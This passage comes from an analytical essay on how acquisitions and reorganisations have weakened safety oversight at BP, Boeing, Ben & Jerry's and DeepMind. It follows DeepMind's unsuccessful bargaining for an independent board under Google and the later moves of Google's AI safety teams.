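After the merger, BP itself broke up Amoco's central safety organisation because it preferred to let each site run itself. The organisation was large and included a group for process safety, which means preventing fires, explosions and leaks rather than slips and falls. That group wrote detailed standards and reported to a senior vice-president. BP handed most of the organisation's work to the business units, and voluntary committees took over part of the rest. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board found that this saved money but left process safety without a direct line to the refinery's senior executives.

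BP also lost expertise. It outsourced much of its refining technology work, and several hundred engineers left. The Baker Panel reported that the remaining technology group shrank to as few as 35 people before BP started rebuilding it. At Texas City, the central training staff fell from 30 in 1997 to 8 in 2004, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Federal probe cites budget cuts for BP plant blast*.

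The Baker Panel described what remained as "a number of weak process safety voices". Several officials had some responsibility for process safety, but the three executives who made the most important decisions about the American refineries also had to answer for production and costs. Anyone who asked the nuclear panel's question about the rank of a company's senior safety manager would have seen this change years before the explosion.

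BP's rules required managers to check that reorganisations were safe, but the company only informally assessed the changes that followed the merger. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2007) therefore asked OSHA to make companies evaluate the safety effects of mergers, reorganisations and budget cuts. A technology company could make such evaluations voluntarily before moving an AI lab's safety reviewers to a new department.

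### What staff reported and what managers heard

The vent system on the unit that exploded had caused eight earlier incidents. Staff did not enter three of them in any BP database, and the refinery investigated only two as safety incidents. In the five years before the explosion, the liquid in the tower had risen above the gauge's range in more than three-quarters of start-ups, and operators had not reported this.

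Some of this silence came from fear. The refinery's safety plan for 2005 listed incidents going unreported "in fear of consequences" as a key risk. The same plan, dated eight days before the explosion, warned that the refinery would probably kill someone within 12 to 18 months. A consultant's survey in late 2004 had found exceptional fear of a catastrophe. Many workers and local managers therefore did care about the danger, and some said so. The refinery's leader also protested when BP proposed cutting capital spending by another 25% for 2005, but won back less than half of the cut.

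Bonuses gave managers a reason to focus less on process safety. Cost targets made up half of the refinery's bonus formula and safety a tenth, and the only safety measure was the injury rate, which was excellent. In 2003 the refinery stopped counting completed process-safety tasks towards bonuses, and the share completed fell from 95% in 2002 to 79% in 2004. The refinery's process-safety manager linked the drop to the bonus change. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts such a drop.

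It is harder to say whether BP made people more afraid to report hazards. The Baker Panel concluded that Texas City's culture had been bad for many years before the merger, and many operators traced their problems to 1985, when Amoco abolished the unionised post of chief operator. BP then made trust harder to rebuild by repeatedly changing the plant manager. The refinery had nine between 1997 and 2006, five of them between 2001 and 2003.

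At Texas City, the routines had already failed under Amoco. The merger then weakened the authority to object by removing the people senior enough to insist on restoring the routines.

### Five refineries with one owner

The Baker Panel also examined BP's four other American refineries. By 2000 BP owned them all, but they had come from three different companies, so comparing them gives some idea of what each refinery had brought with it. The table's fourth column shows the percentage of full-time safety and environmental staff who said in 2006 that process-safety programmes lacked adequate funding. The figure for Toledo comes from fewer than 25 people.

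| Refinery | Previous owner | Plant managers since 1997 | Safety staff who said funding was inadequate | Safety culture in 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cherry Point | ARCO, until 2000 | 2 | 12% | Very positive |
| Carson | ARCO, until 2000 | 4 | 19% | Generally positive |
| Whiting | Amoco, until 1998 | 5 | 44% | Mixed, improving |
| Texas City | Amoco, until 1998 | 9 | 49% | Long troubled, starting to improve |
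| Toledo | Sohio, until 1987 | 5 | 63% | Weak |

Both ARCO refineries still had good safety cultures six years after BP bought them, even though BP had also dismantled ARCO's central safety organisation. Their workers gave BP little credit for this. Staff at Cherry Point thought they knew best how to run their refinery and were sometimes hostile to head office programmes, including those meant to reduce risk. BP's habit of leaving its sites alone seems to have preserved the culture each already had, which was careful at Cherry Point and neglectful at Texas City. For an AI lab, this means that the value of a promise of autonomy depends on how good the lab's safety culture already is.

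A culture can also change quickly without a sale. Carson had a poor safety record under ARCO for most of the 1990s. After three serious incidents in 1998, its manager, Mike Hoffman, announced that he would tolerate no more, told staff that they could report problems without fear, and got ARCO to pay for repairs. Workers still credited him with the change eight years later. Hoffman wanted to improve safety and had the money to do it, while the last leader of Texas City before the explosion had to argue for his budget.

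Whiting is the closest example here of an acquired site where safety improved. Many of its workers remembered a poor safety culture under Amoco, with managers who cared more about production than safety. Most believed BP had made the refinery safer, and many felt freer to report problems than they had before the merger. In the survey, 84% of Whiting's operators said the refinery's culture encouraged people to raise process-safety concerns. But this evidence is workers' testimony, not accident counts, and the panel collected it in 2006, when BP was spending heavily to repair its reputation. Whiting's workers also complained of old equipment and thin staffing.

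Whiting and Texas City had the same two owners and received the same 25% target in 1999, so the merger and the target can't by themselves explain why only one exploded. The case against BP's management is still strong, but anyone who reads only about Texas City will overestimate how reliably a merger leads to disaster. Whiting's improvement became public only because Texas City exploded and a panel then examined all five refineries. If both refineries had improved, hardly anyone would have written about either.

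The Toledo refinery is another reason to be cautious about blaming mergers. BP had controlled it since 1987, so a recent takeover can't explain its weak culture. People later died there too, in a fire that followed a naphtha release. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Investigation Digest* (2025) mentions the release in its look back at Texas City.

### Boeing and McDonnell Douglas

Critics say Boeing lost its culture to a company it bought. In 1997 Boeing took over McDonnell Douglas, a rival aircraft maker. Harry Stonecipher, who had been running McDonnell Douglas, became Boeing's president and later its chief executive. Critics say he and his colleagues put low costs and high shareholder returns first at a company where engineers used to make the final decisions. They link this change to the two 737 MAX crashes, which killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. In both crashes, a flight-control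 program repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down because of false readings from a single sensor.

The best evidence that values changed at the top is Stonecipher's own statement in 2004 that he had intended to change the culture, so that Boeing was "run like a business rather than a great engineering firm". Engineers noticed the change and went on strike for 40 days in 2000. The next year Boeing moved its headquarters from Seattle, where it built most of its airliners, to Chicago. This history fits well with the nuclear panel's claim that safety culture flows down from senior management. It also suggests that an absorbed team can change its parent if its leaders get the top jobs, although few AI researchers who join a large technology company will ever run it.

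The evidence that the merger caused the crashes is much weaker. Twenty-one years separate the two, and Boeing came under pressure from Airbus in between. In December 2010, Airbus announced a version of its A320 with more efficient engines. American Airlines, a loyal Boeing customer, was about to order it in large numbers, so in 2011 Boeing gave up the idea of an all-new aircraft and hurriedly fitted new engines to the 737, a design from the 1960s. The 737 sits low on the ground and had little room for bigger engines, so Boeing had to position them differently. This changed how the aircraft handled, and Boeing added the fatal program to compensate. Without the merger, Boeing would have faced the same competitor with the same old aircraft. Its aircraft also had dangerous faults before the merger. Investigators blamed a defect in the 737's rudder system for crashes in 1991 and 1994.

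Regulation had also changed. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long let some employees of aircraft makers check designs on its behalf. In 2009 it gave Boeing an Organization Designation Authorization, under which the company selects and manages those employees. Congressional investigators later found an internal Boeing survey from 2016 in which 39% of these employees reported undue pressure. Letting Boeing select and manage them could have weakened its safety checks even without the merger.

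Congress ordered an outside review after the crashes. The expert panel read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents and conducted seven surveys, according to The Air Current. In February 2024 it reported a "disconnect" between senior managers and workers over safety culture, and said that the employees who check aircraft for the FAA doubted whether they could raise problems without retaliation (summarised in Koenig, 2024, for the Associated Press). Boeing also changed its safety training and procedures so often that staff were confused.

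The panel's most useful finding for an AI company is that Boeing managers could punish the employees who do the FAA's checks through their salaries and through the rankings that decide whom to furlough (Patient Safety Learning, *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review*, 2024). They could do this even after Boeing had reduced their opportunities to interfere by reorganising how those employees were managed. An employee with the formal authority to refuse a signature could therefore still have good reason to sign. A parent company that gives its AI safety reviewers a veto should also look at who decides their pay.

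The FAA accepted all 53 of the panel's recommendations, 44 of which were for Boeing, according to the FAA's *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024). Later findings suggest that the problem was real and had persisted. In September 2025 the FAA proposed fines of $3.1 million for violations that included interference with safety staff. The agency said a Boeing employee had pressed one of the company's certifying staff to approve a 737 MAX in time for delivery, even though the certifier had judged that it did not meet the standards. Federal accident investigators had by then finished investigating a panel that blew out of a 737 MAX in flight in January 2024, and they blamed Boeing for failing to give its factory workers adequate training, guidance and oversight.

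None of this can settle whether the 1997 merger damaged Boeing's safety culture. The expert panel examined the period from 2009 onwards, as Aviation News Online's *FAA panel condemns Boeing safety culture* notes, so its evidence begins twelve years after the merger and includes nothing from before it. Critics argue that values failed first among senior leaders, and that checking staff then lost their authority. That loss of authority is well documented, but its link to the merger depends mainly on the order of events and on what Stonecipher said he wanted.

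### Ben & Jerry's and Unilever

Ben & Jerry's had a contract that protected it, unlike Amoco's safety group and Boeing's engineers. The Vermont ice-cream maker was known for its political campaigns, and when the consumer-goods company Unilever bought it in 2000, the merger agreement gave it a board of its own. Unilever could name only a minority of the directors, and the independent ones chose their own successors.

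The agreement divided authority by subject. The board had primary responsibility for the company's social mission and for protecting the essential character of the brand. Unilever had primary responsibility for finance and operations, and for everything the agreement had not assigned to the board. The theory of incomplete contracts calls authority over such unassigned matters residual rights. Unilever also appointed the chief executive, though it had to consult the board first.

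For two decades, no dispute between Unilever and the Ben & Jerry's board reached a court. Then, in July 2021, Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in the Israeli-occupied Palestinian territories. Several American states withdrew pension money from Unilever in response. In June 2022, Unilever sold the Ben & Jerry's business in Israel to the local manufacturer, which could keep selling in the territories. Unilever called the sale an operational decision, but the board called it an attack on the social mission and sued.

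The agreement's weakness was that its categories overlapped. A decision about where to sell ice cream is both commercial and political, so both descriptions were reasonable. A contract that left "safety" to an AI lab and "products" to its parent would have the same problem with a decision to release a model. In August 2022 a federal judge refused to block the sale because the board had not shown that it would suffer irreparable harm. The two sides settled that December, and the sale stood.

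Ben & Jerry's sued Unilever again in November 2024, alleging that Unilever had stopped it from making public statements about the war in Gaza and had threatened to dismantle its board. It later added that Unilever had decided to remove Ben & Jerry's chief executive, David Stever, for supporting the social mission, without properly consulting the board. Unilever rejected the accusations. In September 2025 co-founder Jerry Greenfield resigned, saying the company had lost its independence.

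In December 2025 Unilever spun off its ice-cream business, including Ben & Jerry's, as a separate listed company, The Magnum Ice Cream Company. The Ben & Jerry's board had no say in the change of owner. Within weeks, new governance rules limited directors to nine years of service, which made the chair, Anuradha Mittal, and two other long-serving directors ineligible to stay. Magnum described this as good governance, and term limits are common. But the limit also meant that Ben & Jerry's entered 2026 without the people who had led its fight against Unilever, although the 2000 agreement still gave the board its powers and the second lawsuit was unresolved.

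At Ben & Jerry's, the board's authority failed first. The founders and the board kept their values and, if anything, became more outspoken, and the company kept campaigning and giving to charity for years under Unilever. As one would expect from Aghion and Tirole's model, Unilever left the board alone until a decision became expensive.

The case is also subject to selection bias, since agreements that work quietly produce no court records. Nobody's safety depended on the outcome, so it provides little evidence of how an owner would treat a board that warned of a dangerous product. But the written agreement did allow the board to sue its owner and obtain a settlement, which a team with only a verbal promise of autonomy could hardly have done.

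The design was also flawed because Unilever could act first, and the board then had to persuade a judge to undo the decision. The judge took about seven weeks to refuse, by which time an AI company could have released a model to millions of people. An oversight board for an AI lab, such as the one DeepMind's founders proposed to Google, would be in a stronger position if the contract required the owner to hold back a disputed model until the board agreed or a court overruled the board.

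## DeepMind's bargaining with Google over control, 2014 to 2023

DeepMind's founders wanted a board that Google could not control, roughly like the one Ben & Jerry's had obtained from Unilever. They were still negotiating for it seven years after selling to Google, and they never got it.

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman started DeepMind in London in 2010 to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that could do anything the human brain can. The fullest account of their dealings with Google is Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine* (2026), a biography of Hassabis, but several of the most important details rest only on Mallaby's interviews. At the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Fellows' Book Launch Series*, Mallaby said he had spent more than thirty hours with Hassabis and spoken to about a hundred other people. He let Hassabis comment on the text without promising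 to change anything. Hassabis disliked the chapter about his attempts to leave Google, so it is probably not the version of events he would have chosen. But Mallaby plainly admires him, and one side's memories of a negotiation can leave out the other side's reasons.

### The terms of the sale

Hassabis had always told his employees that DeepMind would stay independent, because he thought this was the best way to keep its technology from becoming dangerous. But by the end of 2012 he was ready to sell. Peter Thiel, the first major investor, had stopped putting in money, and large companies had begun bidding for AI researchers. Google paid $44 million for the Toronto professor Geoffrey Hinton and two of his students in an auction; DeepMind had also bid but soon dropped out.

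According to *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023), DeepMind's founders set two conditions for a buyer. Nobody could use DeepMind's technology for military purposes, and an independent board of technologists and ethicists had to oversee any AGI. Facebook offered the founders a bigger payout but would not agree to the conditions. Google bought the company for about $650 million in a deal announced in January 2014. Google's 2026 contract with the Pentagon later called the military condition into question.

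This suggests that the founders gave up money for safety. Their safety conditions may have ruled out Facebook, but the founders also had other reasons to prefer Google. Mallaby told the Council on Foreign Relations that Hassabis had tested Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg over dinner by mentioning augmented reality and 3D printing. Zuckerberg was as excited about those as about AI, so Hassabis concluded that his enthusiasm meant little. Hassabis turned down Elon Musk, who also wanted to buy the company, because Musk had too little computing power. An independent *Book review* of Mallaby's biography concludes that DeepMind chose Google mainly because Google credibly promised enough computing power.

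The condition about AGI apparently became a contract. 9to5Google's *DeepMind will control any artificial general intelligence it creates, not Alphabet/Google* summarises a 2019 article in The Economist's magazine *1843* that relied on one unnamed person familiar with the deal. According to this person, the two companies signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement in the year before the purchase. It stopped Google from taking control of DeepMind's intellectual property unilaterally and gave an Ethics Board sole control of any AGI DeepMind might create. The board's membership was secret, but all three founders were rumoured to be on it.

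If the source was right, the founders had made control depend on the arrival of AGI, much as the start-up deals that Hart described made control depend on an event. But there is no agreed test for AGI. Until someone established that it had arrived, Google could develop and sell increasingly capable models without triggering the clause, so the agreement would have protected the founders least during the years when they were most likely to need it.

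If the rumour about the founders' seats was true, the board would have protected their own control as well as the public interest, which is a separate aim. The founders might have been more careful than Google's executives, but outsiders would have had to trust that they were.

### One meeting at SpaceX

The board that Google had promised met on 14 August 2015 in a conference room just outside Musk's office at SpaceX, his rocket company. Besides Musk and Hassabis, those present included Larry Page, Google's co-founder and chief executive, its chairman Eric Schmidt, and Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn. Musk came away thinking the board was a sham. *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI* (Isaacson, 2023) calls this the board's "first and only meeting" but seems to place it before May 2015. The August date comes from Metz and colleagues, who are more specific and had three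 sources for their account of the meeting.

The board probably failed because of who was on it. DeepMind had asked for an independent board, but two of its members, Page and Schmidt, ran the company it was supposed to restrain. Musk was not neutral either. He had invested in DeepMind, tried to raise money to stop Google from buying it, and told Hassabis that Page should not control the future of AI. Page and Musk had also quarrelled at one of Musk's birthday parties over whether it would matter if machines replaced people, so the board was unlikely to agree on what counted as a safe AGI.

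By the end of that year, Musk had co-founded OpenAI as a rival to Google. Hoffman joined OpenAI's board. Mallaby, in a passage quoted in the *Book review*, describes how angry Hassabis was that the two had listened to DeepMind's plans and "used what they had heard to double-cross him".

This board never did enough to get in Google's way, so Google did not have to overrule it or take away its powers. Its failure also exposed a problem that any later board would have faced, which was that the outsiders who understood AI well enough to supervise a leading laboratory had often invested in one or might start one. A laboratory that expects its supervisors to become competitors has good reason to tell them little, and they must then approve or refuse what they are shown without knowing enough to judge it.

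### Three, three and three

The founders next tried to settle the balance of power with Google in advance. In Mallaby's account, they proposed a board with three members from DeepMind, three independent members and three from Alphabet, the holding company Google created above itself in 2015.

If such a board decided by simple majority, five of its nine votes would win. DeepMind and Alphabet would each have three members and need two of the independents to prevail, so the independents would decide every serious dispute. Much would then depend on who appointed them. Ben & Jerry's had dealt with this by letting its independent directors choose their own successors. The independents would also learn most of what they knew about a model from the six people arguing over it, which would limit their real authority despite their deciding votes.

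Sundar Pichai, who became Google's chief executive in 2015, objected that AI was central to Google's products. Google was already using DeepMind's research to extend the battery life of Android phones and cut the cost of cooling its data centres. An outside majority with the power to withhold the technology could interfere with products that Google had already sold or planned to sell, which even a chief executive who cared about safety would be reluctant to accept.

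A narrower board that controlled only AGI might have met the objection, but it would have worked only if ordinary products and dangerous future systems used different technology, and increasingly they didn't. A large language model can help someone write an email and also be a step towards AGI. Google could therefore be right to treat a model as a product while DeepMind was right to treat it as a step towards AGI, much as Unilever and the Ben & Jerry's board could both be right about where to sell ice cream.

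Pichai's objection also shows how a promise can weaken when the buyer's leaders change. Page had wanted DeepMind and had agreed to a safety council. According to the *Book review*, the biography documents considerable tension between Hassabis and Pichai around 2017, and Google's founders, who had a better sense of where AI was going, were no longer involved enough to offset Pichai's shorter-term concerns. Pichai had the clearest business reason to refuse DeepMind self-government, and by the time he also became chief executive of Alphabet in December 2019, DeepMind's founders were bargaining with him for it.

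### A plan to leave

DeepMind's best leverage was its staff, because Google owned the company but could not make its researchers stay. Some of them, like the manager of Hart's coal mine, were very hard to replace. This leverage grew in March 2016, when DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat one of the world's best players of the board game Go, about ten years earlier than most researchers had expected. But Google also had its own laboratory in California, Google Brain, so it would still have had AI researchers after a mass resignation in London.

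To make the threat real, the founders needed outside money. Mallaby reports a plan to leave Google, to which Hoffman pledged $1 billion. Hoffman was one of the two men whose part in OpenAI had angered Hassabis, so the founders must have wanted to leave quite badly.

Hoffman's pledge of $1 billion would have replaced Google's money for about a year, since Mallaby told the Council on Foreign Relations that Google put nearly that much into research at DeepMind annually. The founders would also have had to find computing power, the lack of which had counted against Musk's bid, and settle with Google who owned the work DeepMind had done since the sale. The Ethics and Safety Review Agreement might have given them some claim to that work, but a long lawsuit would have been a bad way to start a laboratory with such high expenses.

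The founders stayed, and these obstacles seem enough to explain why. The *Book review* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic later raised enough money as independent companies, though it was hard, so leaving wasn't impossible. But investors had much less evidence in those earlier years that AI would be profitable, and DeepMind's founders had sold the company partly because Hassabis disliked spending time on fundraising.

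A threat can lead to better terms even if nobody carries it out. Google kept negotiating, and the next proposal was more ambitious than the one for a nine-member board.

### The global interest company

Under this proposal, DeepMind would have become a "global interest company", which would serve the world as well as its shareholders. By 2018, according to Mallaby, a term sheet included $15 billion of funding. That would have paid for about fifteen years of research at nearly $1 billion a year, or fewer if costs kept rising.

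The term sheet is the best evidence that Google took the founders' wishes seriously, since companies do not usually negotiate over sums like that to humour a subsidiary. But a term sheet normally records the main points of a deal before lawyers draft the contracts, and most of it is not legally binding. DeepMind's founders never reached a signed agreement on the global interest company, whereas the Ben & Jerry's board could sue Unilever because it had a signed merger agreement.

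Delay probably hurt DeepMind more than it hurt Google. While talks continued, Google kept everything the founders were asking it to give up. DeepMind's losses, which Google covered, kept rising and reached £477 million in 2019. The founders therefore became more dependent on Google's money, while the technology they wanted to take out of its control became more valuable to Google. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a parent company pays closer attention as more profit is at stake, and Google had years to reconsider.

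In December 2019, Suleyman announced that he was leaving DeepMind for a job at Google. According to the *Book review*, he had pushed hardest for an ethics and safety board. The founders' talks with Google continued for another sixteen months without an agreement.

### DeepMind Health and its reviewers

In 2018, the year of the term sheet, Google decided to take over DeepMind Health. The unit had been working with the Royal Free, a group of London hospitals in Britain's National Health Service, on Streams, an app that helped hospital staff manage their tasks. Google moved the unit into its new health division, and 9to5Google says the transfer led to fears about the privacy of patients' data.

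DeepMind's leaders had appointed an independent panel to review the health unit's work. According to Mallaby, the panel ended when the transfer took the unit out of their control. The panel was more modest than the bodies the founders were asking for and had no say over AGI, but unlike the nine-member board, it existed and had work to do.

Amoco's central safety organisation had disappeared in a similar way after the merger with BP. A new owner that reorganises a business may end a review process without deciding that the reviews were a bad idea. DeepMind's founders could hardly have saved the review panel unless the sale contract had protected it by name, and they had sold the company before the health unit began its work with the Royal Free.

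Mind Matters (2019) notes that the sharing of patients' data with DeepMind was found illegal in 2017, before Google took over the unit. DeepMind had been running the project itself, with the operational freedom its founders valued, so Google's control cannot explain that failure. Outside review was useful partly because the founders could also make mistakes. The panel's end meant that DeepMind's reviewers would no longer be there to check how Google handled patients' data, but it does not show that Google handled the data badly.

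### The talks end

Google called off the negotiations in April 2021. The Verge's *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google* and Singh (2021), in *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?*, both give details from a Wall Street Journal report by Parmy Olson, so they do not confirm each other. They do support the outline of Mallaby's story, because Olson's report appeared five years before the biography. Her report also described years of talks, with options that included a partial spin-out and a legal structure of the kind non-profit groups use. The nine-member board, Hoffman's pledge and the $15 billion still rest on Mallaby's account.

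The founders had argued that no single company should control such powerful AI. Google answered that a non-profit structure made no sense after it had spent so much on DeepMind. That spending was not in itself a reason to keep DeepMind, since Google could not get the money back either way. A stronger version of the argument is that Google had funded seven years of research in the hope of owning something valuable, and a non-profit could not have paid it any future profits. Shareholders might reasonably have asked why Google was giving DeepMind away just as it began to look useful.

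Hassabis told the staff on a video call that an ethics board would review DeepMind's work, but its members were mostly senior Google executives. Olson identified it as the Advanced Technology Review Council, reportedly Google's highest review board. Nobody announced what had become of the Ethics Board from the 2014 deal, whose membership and powers had always been unclear.

A council of senior executives has some advantages over the bodies that DeepMind had proposed. Its members know the products, can demand information from any department, and can stop a launch without going to court. But they also answer for Google's revenue, much as BP's refinery executives answered for production and costs. The council could hear DeepMind's researchers, but it could not give them or anyone outside Google a vote that Google's management could not override.

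DeepMind told The Verge that it had discussed various structures over the years and still had "both operational autonomy and Alphabet's full support". There is good evidence for this. Google had paid DeepMind's losses for seven years and let it work on problems with no obvious product. Its protein project, AlphaFold, took about four years. The team's first leader thought the accuracy Hassabis wanted was impossible, and Hassabis replaced him and carried on. The result earned Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026) credits Google's money with letting DeepMind's scientists do exploratory research without worrying much about revenue. A start-up that had to raise money every eighteen months might well have had less time for caution.

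This freedom depended on Google's consent, however. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, DeepMind had a lot of real authority over its research but no formal authority. The founders tried for seven years to establish an outside body with lasting power over how Google used their technology, but they did not succeed. The safety board met once, the nine-member board and the global interest company were never created, and the health panel closed.

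These accounts don't prove that Google's products were less safe in 2021 than they would have been under an independent board, and they don't describe Google overruling DeepMind on a specific safety question during those years. Google may have respected the laboratory's judgement, or DeepMind may not yet have built a product important enough to fight over. Hassabis has since argued that he can influence safety more from within Google, which may be true, but he took that position after the alternatives had failed.

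### The merger with Google Brain

OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. When Mallaby visited soon afterwards, Hassabis told him, "this is war". In April 2023 Pichai merged DeepMind with Google Brain, and Hassabis became head of the combined laboratory, Google DeepMind.

Mallaby told the Council on Foreign Relations that conventional business wisdom would have predicted chaos from merging DeepMind and Google Brain, which had competed for years, disliked each other and worked eight time zones apart. By his account, the merged laboratory instead overtook OpenAI in two and a half years. The merged firms in Weber and Camerer's experiment also recovered most of their speed with practice. Speed is weak evidence about safety culture, though, and a laboratory in a race has a reason to drop the checks that slow it down.

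DeepMind's founders had much less to bargain with than in 2014, when they could have sold to someone else. Google still needed Hassabis, and needed him more as the threat from OpenAI grew, but it gave him a bigger job rather than an independent board.

The merger with Google Brain made DeepMind less separate from Google but more important to it. Previously, a cautious researcher in London could keep a promising system in the laboratory, while Google Brain and the product divisions made their own decisions. After the merger, DeepMind's management was also responsible for the models behind Google's chatbot. Google DeepMind describes its task as using Google's computing infrastructure to create "the next wave of research breakthroughs" and new products. Hassabis therefore had a say in releases that had been outside his remit, but he was also accountable for delivering them on time.

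Much of this arrangement depended on Demis Hassabis. In August 2026 he gave up running the laboratory to become Alphabet's chief scientist, and Koray Kavukcuoglu took over, reporting to Pichai (Axios, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside*, 2026). Some engineers told Fortune they feared the "longstanding firewall" between DeepMind and Google was breaking down (*Google's DeepMind is having an identity crisis*, 2026). Google disputes this and says DeepMind keeps its research autonomy.

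## Safety review and dissent inside Google DeepMind, 2023 to 2026

When Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain in 2023, it promised that the new unit would build "more capable systems more safely and responsibly". Over the next three years, the laboratory tested its models for more dangers and let outsiders test them too. But Google removed a ban on weapons from its AI principles, sold the laboratory's models to the Pentagon despite protests from hundreds of employees, and transferred about 90 people who studied AI risks to the division that handles its lobbying.

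### More testing, slower publishing

Safety practices grew the most. In May 2024 DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework, a plan for spotting severe risks before a model reaches the public. It sets "Critical Capability Levels", the points at which a model without safeguards could do severe harm, for example by helping someone commit a cyberattack or make a biological weapon. DeepMind has revised the framework several times since. According to Google's *Progress Report* (2026), one revision added a level for models that could systematically manipulate the people who talk to them.

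When Google launched Gemini 3 in November 2025, it published a report on how the model compared with these levels and why the company considered it safe to release. The UK AI Security Institute had early access to the model, and independent evaluators such as Apollo Research assessed it. Google also says one of its red teams ran more than 350 exercises in 2025. That number is weak evidence of safety, because a team can run many exercises without fixing anything important. The outside testing is better evidence, even though Google decides what access the testers get.

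Google had been slower with an earlier model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. It released an experimental version in March 2025 and published the model card, a summary of the model's tests and limits, about three weeks later, so the public at first used the model without that safety information. Two reports are too few to show a trend, but a late one followed by an on-time one is evidence against a steady decline.

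DeepMind's alignment team, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, said it grew by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% by August 2024, so it nearly doubled in less than two years. The rest of the laboratory was also hiring, so the team's share of the staff may not have risen.

Some of this would probably have happened without Google. Google DeepMind's *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response* (2023) answered a British minister who had asked about the company's approach to seven areas of safety. Google's *Responsible AI Progress Report* (2025) acknowledges that the Frontier Safety Framework follows an approach proposed by Britain's AI Safety Institute. Independent laboratories published similar frameworks around the same time. Google paid for the tests, but the idea of such a framework came from the whole field.

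DeepMind also became more reluctant to publish its research. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that the laboratory had made it harder to get papers approved and could hold back "strategic" work on generative AI for six months, reportedly to protect Google's lead over competitors. A delay can keep dangerous knowledge from spreading, but it also prevents outsiders from checking the work. DeepMind still published safety research, including a plan that same month for building AGI safely, which assumed that highly capable AI could exist by 2030.

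Google researchers outside DeepMind had already had a similar dispute. Google's *2021 AI Principles Progress Update* (2021) mentions that the company changed its research review process after "a prominent researcher left". The researcher was apparently Timnit Gebru, a leader of Google's ethical AI team, who had clashed with managers over a paper on the risks of large language models. Google said the new process would be more consistent and transparent. DeepMind had therefore joined a company that was used to reviewing sensitive papers before publication.

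### Where the reviewers sat

Google's formal AI reviews began in 2018. Nextgov's *Google Created a ‘Responsible Innovation Team’* (2018) describes three groups that judged the company's uses of AI under a new ethics policy. The central team, Responsible Innovation, belonged to Google rather than DeepMind.

These reviews could hold back a product. *2022 AI Principles Progress Update* (2022) gives the example of Imagen, a Google model that turns text into pictures. Google at first stopped Imagen from drawing people, even in internal tests, because of the risk of deepfakes and violent or pornographic images. Employees who tried the model were disappointed, especially since other companies' models could draw people. Researchers then generated 20,000 artificial faces, found that existing software could recognise the photorealistic ones, and allowed Imagen to draw people whose faces were not photorealistic.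 Google still kept Imagen from the public, partly because the model reproduced social stereotypes. The example comes from Google and makes the company look good, but a real delay to a product that competitors already offered is stronger evidence of a working review process than any policy document.

Over the following years, Google moved its responsibility teams repeatedly.

| When | Who moved | From | To |
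|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Responsible Innovation, the AI Principles reviewers | A central operations team | The Office of Compliance and Integrity, in global affairs |
| By early 2024 | About 90% of the same team | The Office of Compliance and Integrity | Trust and Safety, also in global affairs |
| April 2024 | Responsible AI researchers | Google Research | DeepMind |
| September 2026 | An AI responsibility team of about 90 people | DeepMind | Global affairs |

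Google called the 2022 move a milestone that would give it more centralised governance across all its products. Digital Watch's *Google restructures its responsible AI innovation team* reports that the later split worried employees more. Jen Gennai, who had founded and led Responsible Innovation, left suddenly, and staff questioned whether Google could still keep its promises about responsible AI. Most of the reviewers kept their jobs but lost the senior person who had represented them.

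The researchers who moved to DeepMind in April 2024 had a different job, which was to study the social effects of AI. Tech Brew's *One year after promising to double AI ethics team* (2022) describes how Google had combined five or six teams into one organisation for this work. In *Building for our AI future*, Pichai told employees that the move would bring such researchers "closer to where the models are built and scaled". This integration could have helped safety, because a researcher who sits near the model builders hears about a new ability while there is still time to study it.

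In September 2026 Google moved an AI safety team out of DeepMind and into global affairs. The team tested models for nuclear, biological and chemical risks and studied how chatbots affect people psychologically, according to Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report. Team members feared they would have less access to the Gemini developers' work, and so might not know which questions to ask. Some asked to transfer to research teams that were staying in DeepMind, but managers refused. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) also mentions a worry that the team would become less able to spot cybersecurity threats in new models.

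Google denied that the 2026 move would affect its safety programmes. It said that many teams across the company work on safety, and that putting its responsibility teams closer together would strengthen their ability to "inform safety for our models and products". In 2024 it had instead wanted such staff close to the models. Either arrangement can be sensible, but every move interrupts the work, and staff at Boeing grew confused when it kept changing its safety procedures.

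The move could have made the team more independent, because reviewers in global affairs no longer answer to people who must ship the next Gemini. The nuclear panel wanted this kind of separation between safety units and production. But global affairs also handles lobbying and public policy, so its managers have their own reasons to dislike an alarming result. The loss of access may matter more. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a team's real authority depends on knowing things its boss does not, and a team that learns about an AI model late will know less.

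The refused transfers are a bad sign for retention. Kim found that people who end up with an employer they did not choose leave much faster than people who applied, and these 90 people did not choose their new division. If many of them have left by the end of 2027, Google will still formally have a responsibility team, but far fewer of its members will know how the team used to test.

Other safety work stayed in DeepMind. Accounts of the move don't list the alignment researchers among those who left, and DeepMind kept research teams that the responsibility staff wanted to join. According to Google, DeepMind's Launch Review forum approves each model release, while other forums review the applications that Google builds with the models. The Launch Review forum formalizes the say over releases that DeepMind gained in the 2023 merger.

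But executives make the launch decisions. Google says these reviewers have "expertise in responsible AI" and study the test results before deciding. An AGI Futures Council, made up of Google's senior managers and members of Alphabet's board, makes recommendations on long-term risks. None of these bodies gives outsiders the binding vote that DeepMind's founders had asked for.

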